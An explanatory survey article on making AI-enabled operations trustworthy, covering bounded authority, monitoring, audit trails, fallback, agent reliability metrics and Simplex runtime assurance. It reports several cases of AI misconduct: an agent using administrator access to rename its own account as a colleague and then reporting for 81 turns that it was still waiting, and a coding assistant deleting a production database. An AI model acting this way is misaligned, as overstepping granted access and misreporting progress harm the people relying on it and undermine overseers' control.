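# Operational trustworthiness of AI in critical workflows: limited authority, observability, audit trails and safe fallback

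## What makes an AI-enabled operation trustworthy

Operational trustworthiness is the degree to which people are justified in relying on an entire AI-enabled operation under real working conditions. The operation includes software, staff, procedures and limits as well as the AI model, the program that turns data into a prediction, recommendation or command. Hospitals, airlines and network operators now use models in workflows where a wrong action can hurt someone or interrupt a service that thousands of people need. In these workflows, much happens between the model's output and its effect.

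An imaginary waterworks shows the parts. An AI model there sets the dose of chlorine, and one line describes the path from the river to the tap:

> river sensors → AI model → permission check → dosing pump → drinking water

At a waterworks where a model chooses doses, operators watch the line from a control room, and written procedures tell them when to step in. As a backup, staff can enter fixed doses by hand from a printed table. Even if the model chooses the right dose 99 times in 100 on its test data, the waterworks can still be unsafe because a sensor has stuck, the permission check allows a tenfold dose, the control-room screen shows only hourly averages, or nobody has tried the printed table for three years. In *Mission-Critical AI*, an opinion piece, the payments engineer Sardana (2026) treats models as unreliable components and expects the surrounding architecture to provide the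 reliability.

### Four properties and the questions they answer

Bounded authority limits the worst the system can do by restricting which actions the model can take, how large they can be, how often and for how long. Something other than the model must enforce these limits. A pump controller that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum meets this requirement, but an instruction asking the model for moderate doses does not, because it relies on the model to obey. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of a broker authorized to execute transactions within preset limits. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) adds the question of how much of its authority the system can exercise without review.

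Observability is the ability to tell from available signals what state a system is in and whether it is currently working as intended. This is hard to tell when a model keeps running without error messages while its answers get steadily worse. Sardana attributes many AI incidents to silent changes of this kind, but gives no count.

An operation is auditable if someone independent can later reconstruct what the system did, what information it acted on and under whose authority. A month after an overnight incident at the waterworks, an inspector should be able to find the readings the model received at 03:10, the dose it requested, the dose the pump delivered and the name of the operator on shift. The inspector also needs some assurance that nobody has edited those entries since. A tamper-evident log provides this by making later changes detectable.

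Fallback is what the operation does when people can no longer rely on the AI component. At the waterworks, the fallback is the printed table and somebody who knows how to use it.

### When conditions change

All four properties matter most outside ordinary conditions, and engineers have separate names for the ways in which conditions go wrong.

An operating domain is the set of conditions for which engineers designed and tested a system. For a robot lawnmower, these are dry grass, gentle slopes and no children on the lawn. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) cite the automotive standard ISO 21448, which emphasises defining this domain, detecting when the system has left it and then triggering a safe fallback. They surveyed power grids, vehicles and robots, supercomputing and communication networks, and found no systematic account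 in any of these fields of the conditions under which an AI agent's guarantees stop holding.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model receives in operation and the data its makers used to build or test it. It occurs, for example, when a five-year-old speaks to a voice assistant trained on recordings of adults.

Degraded telemetry means measurements that arrive late, wrong, incomplete or not at all. In a long tunnel, a satnav may keep moving the car along the map at its last known speed without showing the driver that the position is now a guess. Degraded telemetry and distribution shift can look the same on a screen. An unusual reading from the river may mean that the water itself has changed or that the sensor is broken, and each needs a different response.

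A minimal risk condition is the stable, low-danger state that a fallback should reach. For a vehicle, this usually means being parked out of traffic. For a lift in a power cut, it means being stopped at the nearest floor with its doors open. Stopping alone does not guarantee this state, since a lift can stop between floors and trap its passengers.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose two systems each make 1,000 decisions. System A is 99% accurate and flags nothing for review. System B is 97% accurate and flags 27 of its 30 errors, but it also flags a tenth of its correct decisions. These figures are invented for illustration.

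| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 990 | 970 |
| Wrong decisions | 10 | 30 |
| Flags on wrong decisions | 0 | 27 |
| Flags on correct decisions | 0 | 97 |
| Decisions carried out without review | 1,000 | 876 |
| Wrong actions among these | 10 (1%) | 3 (0.34%) |

B does less damage in practice than A, provided that somebody deals properly with the cases it flags, even though A scores better on the usual measure. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) traces the literature on the trade-off between errors and refusals back to Chow in 1970. In that literature, coverage is the share of cases on which a system makes a decision, and selective risk is its error rate among those cases. A has a coverage of 100% and a selective risk of 1%. B's coverage is about an eighth lower, and its selective risk is two thirds lower.

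B requires 124 reviews, of which 97 turn out to be unnecessary. At five minutes each, all 124 reviews take more than ten hours, or about an hour and a half for every wrong action that B avoids relative to A. That is little time to spend preventing a wrong drug dose, but far too much for a wrong parcel refund.

The figures in the table also hold only if reviewers make no mistakes. *READY or Not* (2026) argues that a deferral rate alone cannot show that a deployment is acceptable, because it leaves out what happens to the deferred cases. If reviewers catch only 20 of the 27 flagged errors, B lets through 10 wrong actions, the same number as A. A reviewer who has seen between three and four false alarms for each real one may well start approving by habit. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough. *The safety failures we are not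 instrumenting* (2026) says that oversight is meaningful only where reviewers have enough time, evidence and authority.

Flagging can also change which mistakes people make. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians judged patient cases with predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. For some participants, the system withheld predictions that were mostly wrong. Withholding them reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more conditions that were present.

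B's advantage depends on its ability to identify its own doubtful cases. This requires calibration, meaning that a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration measured on familiar data may not hold after a distribution shift. If B's errors double to 60 and its flags catch only half of them, 30 wrong actions go through. Adding a second model as a checker helps less than one might hope, because two models that agree may be making the same mistake. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* reports earlier research that found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models, including models from different providers.

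### Fifty steps at 99%

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as databases, command lines or web services. Small error rates compound over these steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *t* steps succeed with probability *pᵗ*. An agent with a 99% success rate per step would complete fifty steps without an error about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), and 69 steps less than half the time. To complete fifty steps without an error 99% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.98% per step, or roughly one error in 5,000 steps.

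The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that each step's outcome is independent of the others and that nobody corrects mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) presents the formula with these assumptions but reports that real language models break them, because their accuracy per step changes over a long task and they sometimes correct their own mistakes. These corrections make 61% too low as a forecast of finished tasks, since a failed search does little harm if the agent simply repeats it.

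Shared causes also matter because they can concentrate errors in a few runs. If 99 out of 100 fifty-step runs are flawless and one goes wrong at every step, the average accuracy per step is still 99%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, suggests a similar pattern. It describes runs as either going well or derailing badly, with a trigger that researchers cannot yet reliably predict, and it calls the assumption that errors compound independently a useful null model without empirical confirmation.

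The formula can also be too optimistic, as when engineers measure each step in isolation but a false conclusion from step 3 spoils steps 4 to 50 in the real task.

In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested the formula on 19 models that had to complete chains of requests to simulated web services. Success fell from 93% on single subtasks to 74% on chains of twenty, or to 61% when chains that no model passed are included. Observed success was still 33 percentage points above the product of the single-subtask rates. This comparison calls for some caution, because the grader checked only the final result and the earlier results it depended on, so an agent could pass without getting all twenty subtasks right. The formula's 61% for fifty steps is best read as a warning about scale, and an operator who wants a forecast has to measure whole runs.

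### Where the idea comes from

Engineers were studying when reliance on a system is justified long before they had language models. A joint committee of two professional bodies began working on the terminology of fault-tolerant computing in 1980, and Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues published a mature version in 2004 in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They define dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". They define trust as accepted dependence, and note that this acceptance can be unthinking or even unwilling. Their definitions also cover systems that include people and organisations.

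Many of the terms used today have earlier counterparts in the work of Avižienis and colleagues. They distinguish signalled failures from unsignalled ones and from false alarms, and Systems A and B differ only in this respect. They describe degraded modes that range from slightly reduced service to safe shutdown, and they call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, which is similar to the idea of a minimal risk condition. They also define integrity as the absence of improper alterations, including unauthorised ones, and their definition of accountability requires a dependable record of who performed an operation.

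AI changes the evidence available for trusting a system. Sifakis argues that trust in a traditional system rests on provable properties, fault tolerance and known limits, whereas a learned model's behaviour emerges from millions of parameters. He puts the requirement for safety-critical tasks at around 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one failure in more than 11,000 years of continuous operation, and considers it out of reach for AI components at present. If he is right, no foreseeable improvement in accuracy will remove the need for limits and backups around the model.

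The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) brought the subject into AI policy with its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. Accuracy is part of validity and reliability. NIST says resilient systems should "degrade safely and gracefully" when necessary. It treats all seven characteristics as attributes of a socio-technical system, which includes people. NIST is now revising the framework.

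In their July 2026 survey, Al-Refai and colleagues assess trustworthiness on five dimensions: safety within set constraints, reliability even under stress, transparency about how an agent reached its decisions, accountability backed by an audit trail, and privacy together with security. They apply these to ten stages of an agent's work, from perception to audit, and treat trustworthiness as a property of the whole workflow rather than of the model alone. Apart from dedicated evaluation frameworks, no system they reviewed scored strongly on more than two or three dimensions. The scores are their own qualitative ratings, so the exact number deserves less weight than the general finding that systems perform unevenly across the dimensions.

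Another framework, *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026), has three pillars. No standard sets the list of bounded authority, observability, auditability and fallback. The list is a working selection of properties that an operator can build and inspect. It omits some that NIST includes, so an operation could have all four and still treat people unfairly or leak their data.

Practitioners also disagree about what proves a system trustworthy. In the interview study *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a developer of airline crew-planning software says trust comes from results in use, where some 10,000 crew members look at their rosters and wonder why they did not get a better one. Relying on user feedback works when it comes quickly and a bad answer is tolerable, so it is not a suitable way to set a waterworks' maximum chlorine dose.

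### How the properties depend on one another

A fallback needs a trigger, which may come from a person or a runtime monitor. A runtime monitor is a component that checks a running system against stated conditions and raises an alarm or starts the fallback. If the monitor can switch control from an unverified controller to a verified one, engineers call this runtime assurance.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which nearly every safeguard was missing. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code, then copy it and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. Instead of looking Alex up, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting. The run ended after 22 minutes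 with nothing copied and the account still under its new name.

A limit on changes to user accounts would have stopped the renaming. A monitor that counted turns without progress could have stopped the waiting. Restarting the agent does not restore an account in someone else's system, so the fallback would then have needed a record of what the agent had already changed. Researchers could at least use the log of 201 events to work out what had happened.

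Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, evidence against the error was already present before the failure, but the agents made no use of it in 88% of those runs. In 31% of the failed runs, a deviation did raise an alarm, yet the faulty state remained afterwards. A language model annotated the runs. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot be used to estimate how often agents catch their mistakes in time. Unlike a single failure rate, the data distinguish information that never led to an alarm from alarms that led to no effective response.

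Limits and records also depend on each other. The manager of the waterworks needs a record of delivered doses to show that the pump never exceeded its maximum, and that record is weak evidence if the model has permission to edit it. Al-Refai and colleagues call auditability the "evidentiary backbone" of trustworthiness for this reason. Limits also give observers time to act. If the controller lets the dose change only slightly every ten minutes, an operator who notices a problem after half an hour can still correct it.

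A fallback must also be unaffected by the fault that disabled the main system. Avižienis and colleagues warn of common-mode failures, in which parts that designers assumed were independent fail together. If the printed table at the waterworks relies on the stuck sensor's reading, staff who follow it will enter a wrong dose by hand.

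## Measuring the reliability of AI agents apart from their accuracy

Benchmarks for AI agents usually report only the share of tasks an agent completed in a single run. An operator cannot tell from this figure whether the agent would complete the same tasks tomorrow, whether a failing database would disrupt it, or how much damage it did on the tasks it failed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) measured these things separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear reactors, cars and railway signals, and found four concerns that recur across these fields. Engineers want a system to behave the same way under the same conditions (consistency), to keep working when conditions get worse (robustness), to fail in ways that people can anticipate (predictability) and to do little harm when it fails (safety).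 The team turned these concerns into twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and applied them to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

### How the tests worked

Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. The team used 165 questions from GAIA, which have short factual answers that take several steps of web searching, file reading or calculation to find. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer, follows the airline's rules and changes bookings in a database, and it passes if the database ends up in the right state. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so the team used only the other 26.

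The agents did every task five times under identical conditions, with deliberate randomness switched off where the model allowed it. The team then ran the tasks again under altered conditions. In one test, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reworded each instruction five times in the style of a hurried customer, with abbreviations and typing errors. Another test changed the format of the data but not its content, so a departure time of 14:00:00 came back as 2:00 PM. In a third, software between the agent and its tools made some tool calls fail. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the records of the runs for broken rules, such as a refund larger than the fare.

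### Two agents that are right half the time

Outcome consistency shows most clearly what accuracy leaves out. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on a task, its score for that task is (2*p* − 1)², and its overall score is the average over all tasks.

Two agents can both be 50% accurate but differ in consistency. If one always solves the same half of the tasks and always fails the other half, its *p* is 1 or 0 on every task, so (2*p* − 1)² is always 1 and its consistency is 1. If the other solves every task half the time, its *p* is always 0.5 and its consistency is 0. An operator can find out which tasks the consistent agent fails and withhold permission for those. The inconsistent agent has no fixed set of tasks that it fails, and one success on a task is poor evidence about the next attempt.

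Over five runs, an agent that tossed a coin on every task would score 0.2 on average rather than zero, because five runs cannot split evenly and chance makes some tasks look more consistent than they are. Published scores should be discounted for this. They also depend on the version of the formula. In *New Paper*, a post on the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%, but the formula then in use assigned zero to any task with mixed results. The team has since corrected the formula, after four readers pointed out the mistake.

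An agent that keeps failing a task also counts as consistent, so a high consistency score is a good sign only if accuracy is decent too. The top three agents in the ranking on Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA* page have accuracies of 35%, 20% and 28%.

The team also compared the paths agents took across repeated runs. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order. The result may be just as good, but an auditor who has learned how an agent handled one refund cannot assume it handled the next in the same order.

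### Faults, formats and phrasing

Fault robustness is an agent's accuracy with injected faults divided by its accuracy without them, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, and so does one that drops from 40% to 36%. The ratio separates the effect of the faults from the agent's general ability.

Most models scored close to 1 in the fault test and coped almost as well with altered data formats, but the fault test was mild. The software disturbed one tool call in five, but in the published pseudocode it then retried the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would have ended in a lasting fault for the agent to handle. Nine tenths of the faults were also obvious, such as a timeout or an error message, and the rest were incomplete, garbled or empty responses. The test did not include plausible but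 false values, like the reading of the waterworks' stuck sensor. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how agents handle degraded telemetry.

Rewording the tasks caused more trouble than technical failures did, which Rabanser and colleagues find counterintuitive. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, where the rules and available tools leave few ways to misread a request, but several lost a good deal on GAIA, where a slightly different reading can lead to a different search. Part of the effect may come from rewordings that changed how hard a task was. One sample question in the paper asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one of its rewordings already names Paris, which makes the question easier. Other rewordings may have made tasks harder.

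### Knowing which answers to doubt

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages because its website chatbot had told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy ruled this out, and the chatbot had given no sign of doubt. Confidence scores might catch such cases if they are reliably lower for wrong answers than for correct ones.

To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues grouped each agent's results by stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its success rate. If the average confidence is 90% and the success rate is 55%, the gap is 0.35. The calibration score is 1 minus the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. Newer models were generally better calibrated, especially Claude models. On τ-bench, however, all the agents were severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models improved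 somewhat.

Calibration alone doesn't show which cases a person should review. An agent that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to find its errors. The ability to separate successes from failures is called discrimination, and the team measured it as the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The 15 agents on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* score between 0.54 and 0.75 when averaged over both benchmarks, and the most accurate agent, which completes 80% of its tasks, scores 0.54. System B in the earlier example flagged 27 of its 30 errors while interrupting about an eighth of its work. An agent whose confidence is close to guesswork would have to flag nearly nine tenths of its work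 to catch as many.

### Safety as frequency times severity

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. One agent on the dashboard broke a rule in 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.53, so its score is 1 − 0.06 × 0.53, or about 0.97. A broken rule counts even if no harm followed. For example, an agent that skips the identity check because the caller knows the booking number may well be talking to the right person, but it would also let through a stranger who guessed a number.

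Overall reliability is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. The team left safety out of the average because high scores on the other measures could hide a rare disaster, such as when Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's production database. Instead, it treats safety as a hard constraint that allows no decline.

The safety score is also an average, so it can hide the difference between frequent minor violations and rare serious ones. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of its tasks scores 0.99 (1 − 0.04 × 0.25), the same as an agent that does the most serious kind of harm in 1% of its tasks. An operator choosing between them needs to see frequency and severity separately, and preferably a description of the worst cases. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong amount in a charge or refund. The newest models broke the fewest rules,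 and severe violations were rare.

### When the right answer is to hand over

GAIA accepts only answers that match its key, so an agent that stops and asks for help fails the task. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) would count asking for help as reliable behaviour if the agent had noticed that its reasoning was incomplete or unsupported. Many operations depend on a model to decide when a case should go to a person or a stronger system.

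*Lost in the Fallback* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose a fallback when a rule requires it. It studied typed decision models, which are small models that pick one option from a fixed list, for instance to send a customer's request to the right department. In one benchmark, TREC50, questions fall into 50 types. The model sees the full list but can choose only one of fifteen types or "Other", which covers the remaining 35.

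"How far is it from Denver to Aspen?" is a question about distance. In one version of the test, "distance" is among the fifteen types listed and is the right choice. In the other version, "mountain" replaces it, so the right choice is "Other". The question, the 50 types, the other fourteen regular options and the position of every option are the same in both versions.

Intern-Decision, a model with four billion parameters, correctly sorted 329 of the benchmark's 500 questions in a separate test that offered all 50 types. On these 329, it chose correctly 97.9% of the time when the right type was an option, but 23.1% of the time when the right choice was "Other". For the question about Denver and Aspen, it chose "mountain".

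The low figure comes from one wording of the rule, which defines "Other" as every type not covered by the remaining options. A second wording means the same thing but lists the 35 types by name. Over all 500 questions, Intern-Decision correctly chose "Other" 59.4% of the time with the list and 22.6% with the first wording. Kev, a model of the same size, was correct 88.0% and 74.0% of the time, respectively.

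The failure does not come only from misreading the question. When Xie and colleagues gave another model, JevK5, the correct type along with the question, it made no mistakes if that type was an option. Under the exclusion wording, however, it chose "Other" in only 14.8% of the cases that required it. Some models can do this well. When Kev received only the type of a banking enquiry, it was right in both versions for at least 98% of enquiries.

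A further experiment more closely resembled a real handover. The model could either answer or defer to a stronger, more expensive model. The researchers gave it estimates of the quality of both answers and of the extra cost, and told it to defer if the stronger model's quality minus the weighted cost exceeded its own. Each question appeared twice, with only the cost weight changed, which reversed the correct decision. None of the four models decided correctly under both weights on any question, and two never deferred at all. When the researchers did the arithmetic and supplied the results, two models got every pair right, but another still got fewer than half right.

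To choose a fallback, the model must recognise the type of case and then apply the rule. Ordinary software can do the second step with a lookup table. When Intern-Decision only named the type and a program did the lookup, both versions of the test came out right for 65.8% of the TREC50 questions, compared with 21.0% when the model chose directly under the exclusion wording. However, unnecessary handovers rose from 1.4% to 22.8%, because the model misjudged many types and the program applied the rule to those wrong types. Where a missed handover can injure someone, this is usually a good trade-off, as long as enough staff are available to take the extra cases.

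A test that counts only unnecessary handovers can also show an improvement when a model has become worse. When Xie and colleagues renamed the fallback from "Other" to "None" for a model called SemIf, unnecessary handovers fell from 10.2% to 6.3% because the model became less likely to hand over. The share of questions that it handled correctly in both versions also fell, from 43.8% to 22.7%.

The 23.1% figure comes from small models on sorting tasks and should not be used as an estimate for other systems, since a large general-purpose agent may follow such a rule far better. But it shows that a model can recognise a case and still not do what the rule requires, so operators need to test handovers with cases where handing over is the right answer. Where software can check the condition directly, such as a missing reading or an amount above a limit, the model does not need to make the decision.

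### Will more capable models solve the problem?

An agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent. There is some sign that more accurate agents are more consistent even well short of perfect accuracy. The Princeton University figures below are averages over both benchmarks.

| Measure | Lowest of 15 agents | Highest of 15 agents | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
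| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Fault robustness | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Safety | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

Across the 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.9, so more accurate agents are usually more reliable too. Reliability is also improving, though slowly. Rabanser and colleagues concede that if the trend in their preprint continued linearly, agents would be fully reliable in three years. They also grant that people might tolerate failures in 1% of cases, even unpredictable ones.

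However, ten more percentage points of accuracy go with only about 0.03 more reliability, and some of that is an effect of the scoring. The overall figure measures predictability with the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between stated confidence and result. For an agent that always claims 100% confidence, this score equals its accuracy, so it rises when the agent succeeds more often, even if the agent gets no better at recognizing its own mistakes. Because the agents were so overconfident on τ-bench, this effect probably accounts for part of the moderate improvement there.

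Consistency is the part of reliability that has improved least as models have become more capable. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of attempting a task. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives an overall reliability of 0.79 on one benchmark and 0.89 on the other, so the kind of task affects reliability about as much as two years of model releases.

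Scale also had mixed effects in the fallback experiment. The smallest version of Intern-Decision, with 0.8 billion parameters, chose "Other" in fewer than 4% of the TREC50 cases that required it, under either wording. The version with four billion parameters did much better under both, but the gap between its results for the two wordings was 36.8 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for the smallest version, so its success depended heavily on a choice of words that should not matter.

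Rabanser and colleagues doubt the three-year projection because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. They think an autonomous agent in a high-stakes setting needs an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before the pattern of its failures stops mattering, and that agents built on language models are not on course to reach it. They present this as a judgement about the future, and their data cannot settle it. They accept lower accuracy where a person checks the output, because an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may still be a useful assistant.

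The evidence has other limits. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and τ-bench has only 26 tasks, so one task changes accuracy by almost four percentage points. GPT-4o judged the safety of models much newer than itself. On each benchmark, the team gave every model the same scaffold, the program that passes tasks and tools to the model. The choice of scaffold can matter a lot. On a different benchmark in Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with another scaffold, and correcting some grading errors raised its score further. In GAIA, some agents could find the answers in a file or online until the team blocked access to them.

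All 15 models also have successors by now, and newer results rarely include repeated runs. One exception is *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, for which Toloka, a company that supplies data to AI developers, gave 18 models routine office tasks and counted the share that each solved in all five runs. GPT-5.5 came first with 52%, but the Princeton study had already tested that model. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has results for later models. Of its 122 long professional tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9%, Claude Opus 5.5 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%. These models are evidently still far from perfect accuracy on demanding work, and simple pass rates cannot show whether they fail on the same tasks each time or detect their own failures.

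The data indicate that, up to the spring of 2026, better agents were somewhat more reliable, but by less than their accuracy suggested, and in some respects they were hardly more reliable at all. It is unclear whether this gap between accuracy and reliability will last.

Showing with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds more than 99.9% of the time takes about 3,000 independent trials without a single failure. Five runs of 26 tasks give only 130 trials, and a perfect result would at best rule out failure rates above 2.3%. Pan and colleagues add that such evidence applies only to the exact configuration tested, so after a change of model, prompt or tool, whatever the change affects must be tested again. An operator who replaces the model twice a year would have to run the 3,000 trials every six months, or restrict what the agent can do so that a less reliable one is acceptable.

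## Learned controllers with fixed limits and a backup controller

Engineers can use a controller they do not fully trust if a simpler one is ready to take over. A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands, such as how far to open a valve or how hard to brake. The best-known design with such a backup is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. Engineers first used it to test new controllers on equipment that a bad command could wreck. It is the classic form of runtime assurance, and it now lets engineers use neural networks to control physical machines without first proving the networks safe.

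### How Simplex works

The design has three components. A high-performance controller does the job well but comes with no guarantee, and today it is often a neural network. A backup controller does less, perhaps only braking or holding the machine steady, but is simple enough for engineers to verify mathematically. A monitor determines which of the two controls the machine. Many times a second, the components go through the same cycle:

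1. Sensors measure the state of the machine, for example its position and speed.
2. The high-performance controller computes a command.
3. The monitor predicts the state that this command would lead to by the next cycle.
4. If the backup could still keep the machine safe from that state, the monitor passes the command on to the motors.
5. If not, the backup takes over and keeps control until the machine is well within its limits again.

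*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this design as separating capability from authority. The learned controller can propose any command, but it has authority to act only while the safety conditions hold. The backup does not have to perform as well as the learned controller.

### Safe states and recoverable states

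Two sets of states determine when the monitor has to step in. The safe set contains every state that meets the safety requirement at that moment. The recoverable set contains the states from which the backup can keep the machine in the safe set from then on. A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a wall 30 m away has not hit anything, so its state is safe. But if it needs 50 m to stop, its state is not recoverable, and switching to the backup can no longer prevent a collision.

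Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) build the recoverable set in two steps in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*. They start with the backup's region of attraction, which contains all states from which the backup returns the machine to stable operation. They then remove the states that break a safety rule and require that the backup never leads out of the remaining set. They remove these states because a stable machine can still do harm. For example, a robot returning to its path may swing from side to side and hit a lamp post.

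The monitor must switch to the backup controller before the next command could take the machine out of the recoverable set. If it switches only after the machine has left that set, the backup takes over in a state that nobody has shown it can handle.

### A worked example

Suppose a learned controller drives a vehicle at 20 m/s towards a fixed obstacle. The backup controller can only brake, at 5 m/s², and the brakes take effect after 0.5 s. The vehicle covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m during the delay and 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 m while braking, so it needs 50 m to stop.

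If the monitor checks the distance ten times a second, a 50 m threshold is slightly too short, because a vehicle 51 m away at one check is 49 m away at the next. The threshold has to be larger by the 2 m the vehicle covers between checks, and by a little more if the learned controller could accelerate in that time.

If the position data are 1 s old and the speed is known and constant, the vehicle may be 20 m closer to the obstacle than the data indicate, so the monitor must switch when the reported distance falls to 70 m. The delay shortens the stretch of road on which the learned controller is allowed to drive by 20 m.

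| Conditions at 20 m/s | Distance at which the backup must take over |
|---|---|
| Current data, continuous checks | 50 m |
| Checks every 0.1 s, constant speed | 52 m |
| Checks every 0.1 s, controller may accelerate at 3 m/s² | 53.4 m |
| Position data 1 s old | 70 m |
| Wet road that halves the braking to 2.5 m/s² | 90 m |
| Wet road and position data 1 s old | 110 m |

Degraded telemetry also reduces the permitted speed. If the sensors detect obstacles from 60 m away, the vehicle may travel at about 22 m/s with current data but only at about 18 m/s with data that are 1 s old. A monitor can make this adjustment only if every measurement has a reliable timestamp from which it can calculate the data's age.

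### Switching, filtering and blending

A safety filter changes each command as little as possible, whereas a Simplex monitor hands over control completely. A command is permitted if the next state remains recoverable. Given the learned controller's command *u*, the filter selects the permitted command *v* that minimizes (*v* − *u*)², so it leaves *u* unchanged when *u* is permitted.

In the example above, suppose the vehicle is 53 m from the obstacle and the learned controller commands an acceleration of 3 m/s². A switching monitor would reject this command and start braking. A filter would allow an acceleration of just under 2.2 m/s² for the next tenth of a second, then tighten the limit at every check until it allowed only braking. A filter interferes less than a switching monitor, which is useful when the learned controller is nearly right.

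However, the filter has to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) points out that for some machines it is hard to guarantee that the computer will finish in time. When several constraints conflict, there may be no permitted command. Near the boundary of the safe set, small fluctuations can switch a constraint on and off rapidly, which makes the machine jerk and wears out its motors.

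A third approach, blending, uses a weighted average of both controllers' outputs and gives the backup more weight as danger approaches. This makes the transition smoother, but averaging two good commands can produce a bad one. If one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the averaged command steers straight into it. Jäger and colleagues consider blending hard to verify for this kind of reason, and they prefer Simplex where computing power is limited. Zheng and colleagues suggest combining a filter that handles single bad commands with a backup that takes over when the assumptions behind the learned controller no longer hold.

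### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two machines to test the design with neural networks. In both, a single chip runs two separate virtual computers. One runs the neural network under Linux and has no access to the motors, so a fault or break-in there cannot reach them directly. The other runs the monitor and the backup controller, and every command passes through it.

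The first machine is a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a pole swings freely at the arm's end. The task is to keep the pole upright. The neural network has only 769 adjustable numbers and learned the task in simulation. The backup is a standard linear controller, whose output is a weighted sum of the current errors.

Four numbers describe the pendulum's state: the angles of the arm and the pole, and how fast each is changing. Nobody can calculate the exact recoverable set, so Nesti and colleagues fitted an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, inside it. If **x** is the list of the four numbers, measured from the balanced position, and *P* is a fixed table of weights, then **x**ᵀ*P***x** is a number that rises from 0 at balance to 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The backup takes over when this number reaches 1 and returns control only when it falls below 0.1.

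In one test, somebody pushed the pole. The network made things worse, the index rose, and the backup brought the pole back to balance before the network resumed control. The monitor also detects when the network is too slow by checking whether its latest command is new. Slowness is a realistic concern because the network's side had to respond within 4 ms, and the slowest of 10,000 responses took 3.98 ms.

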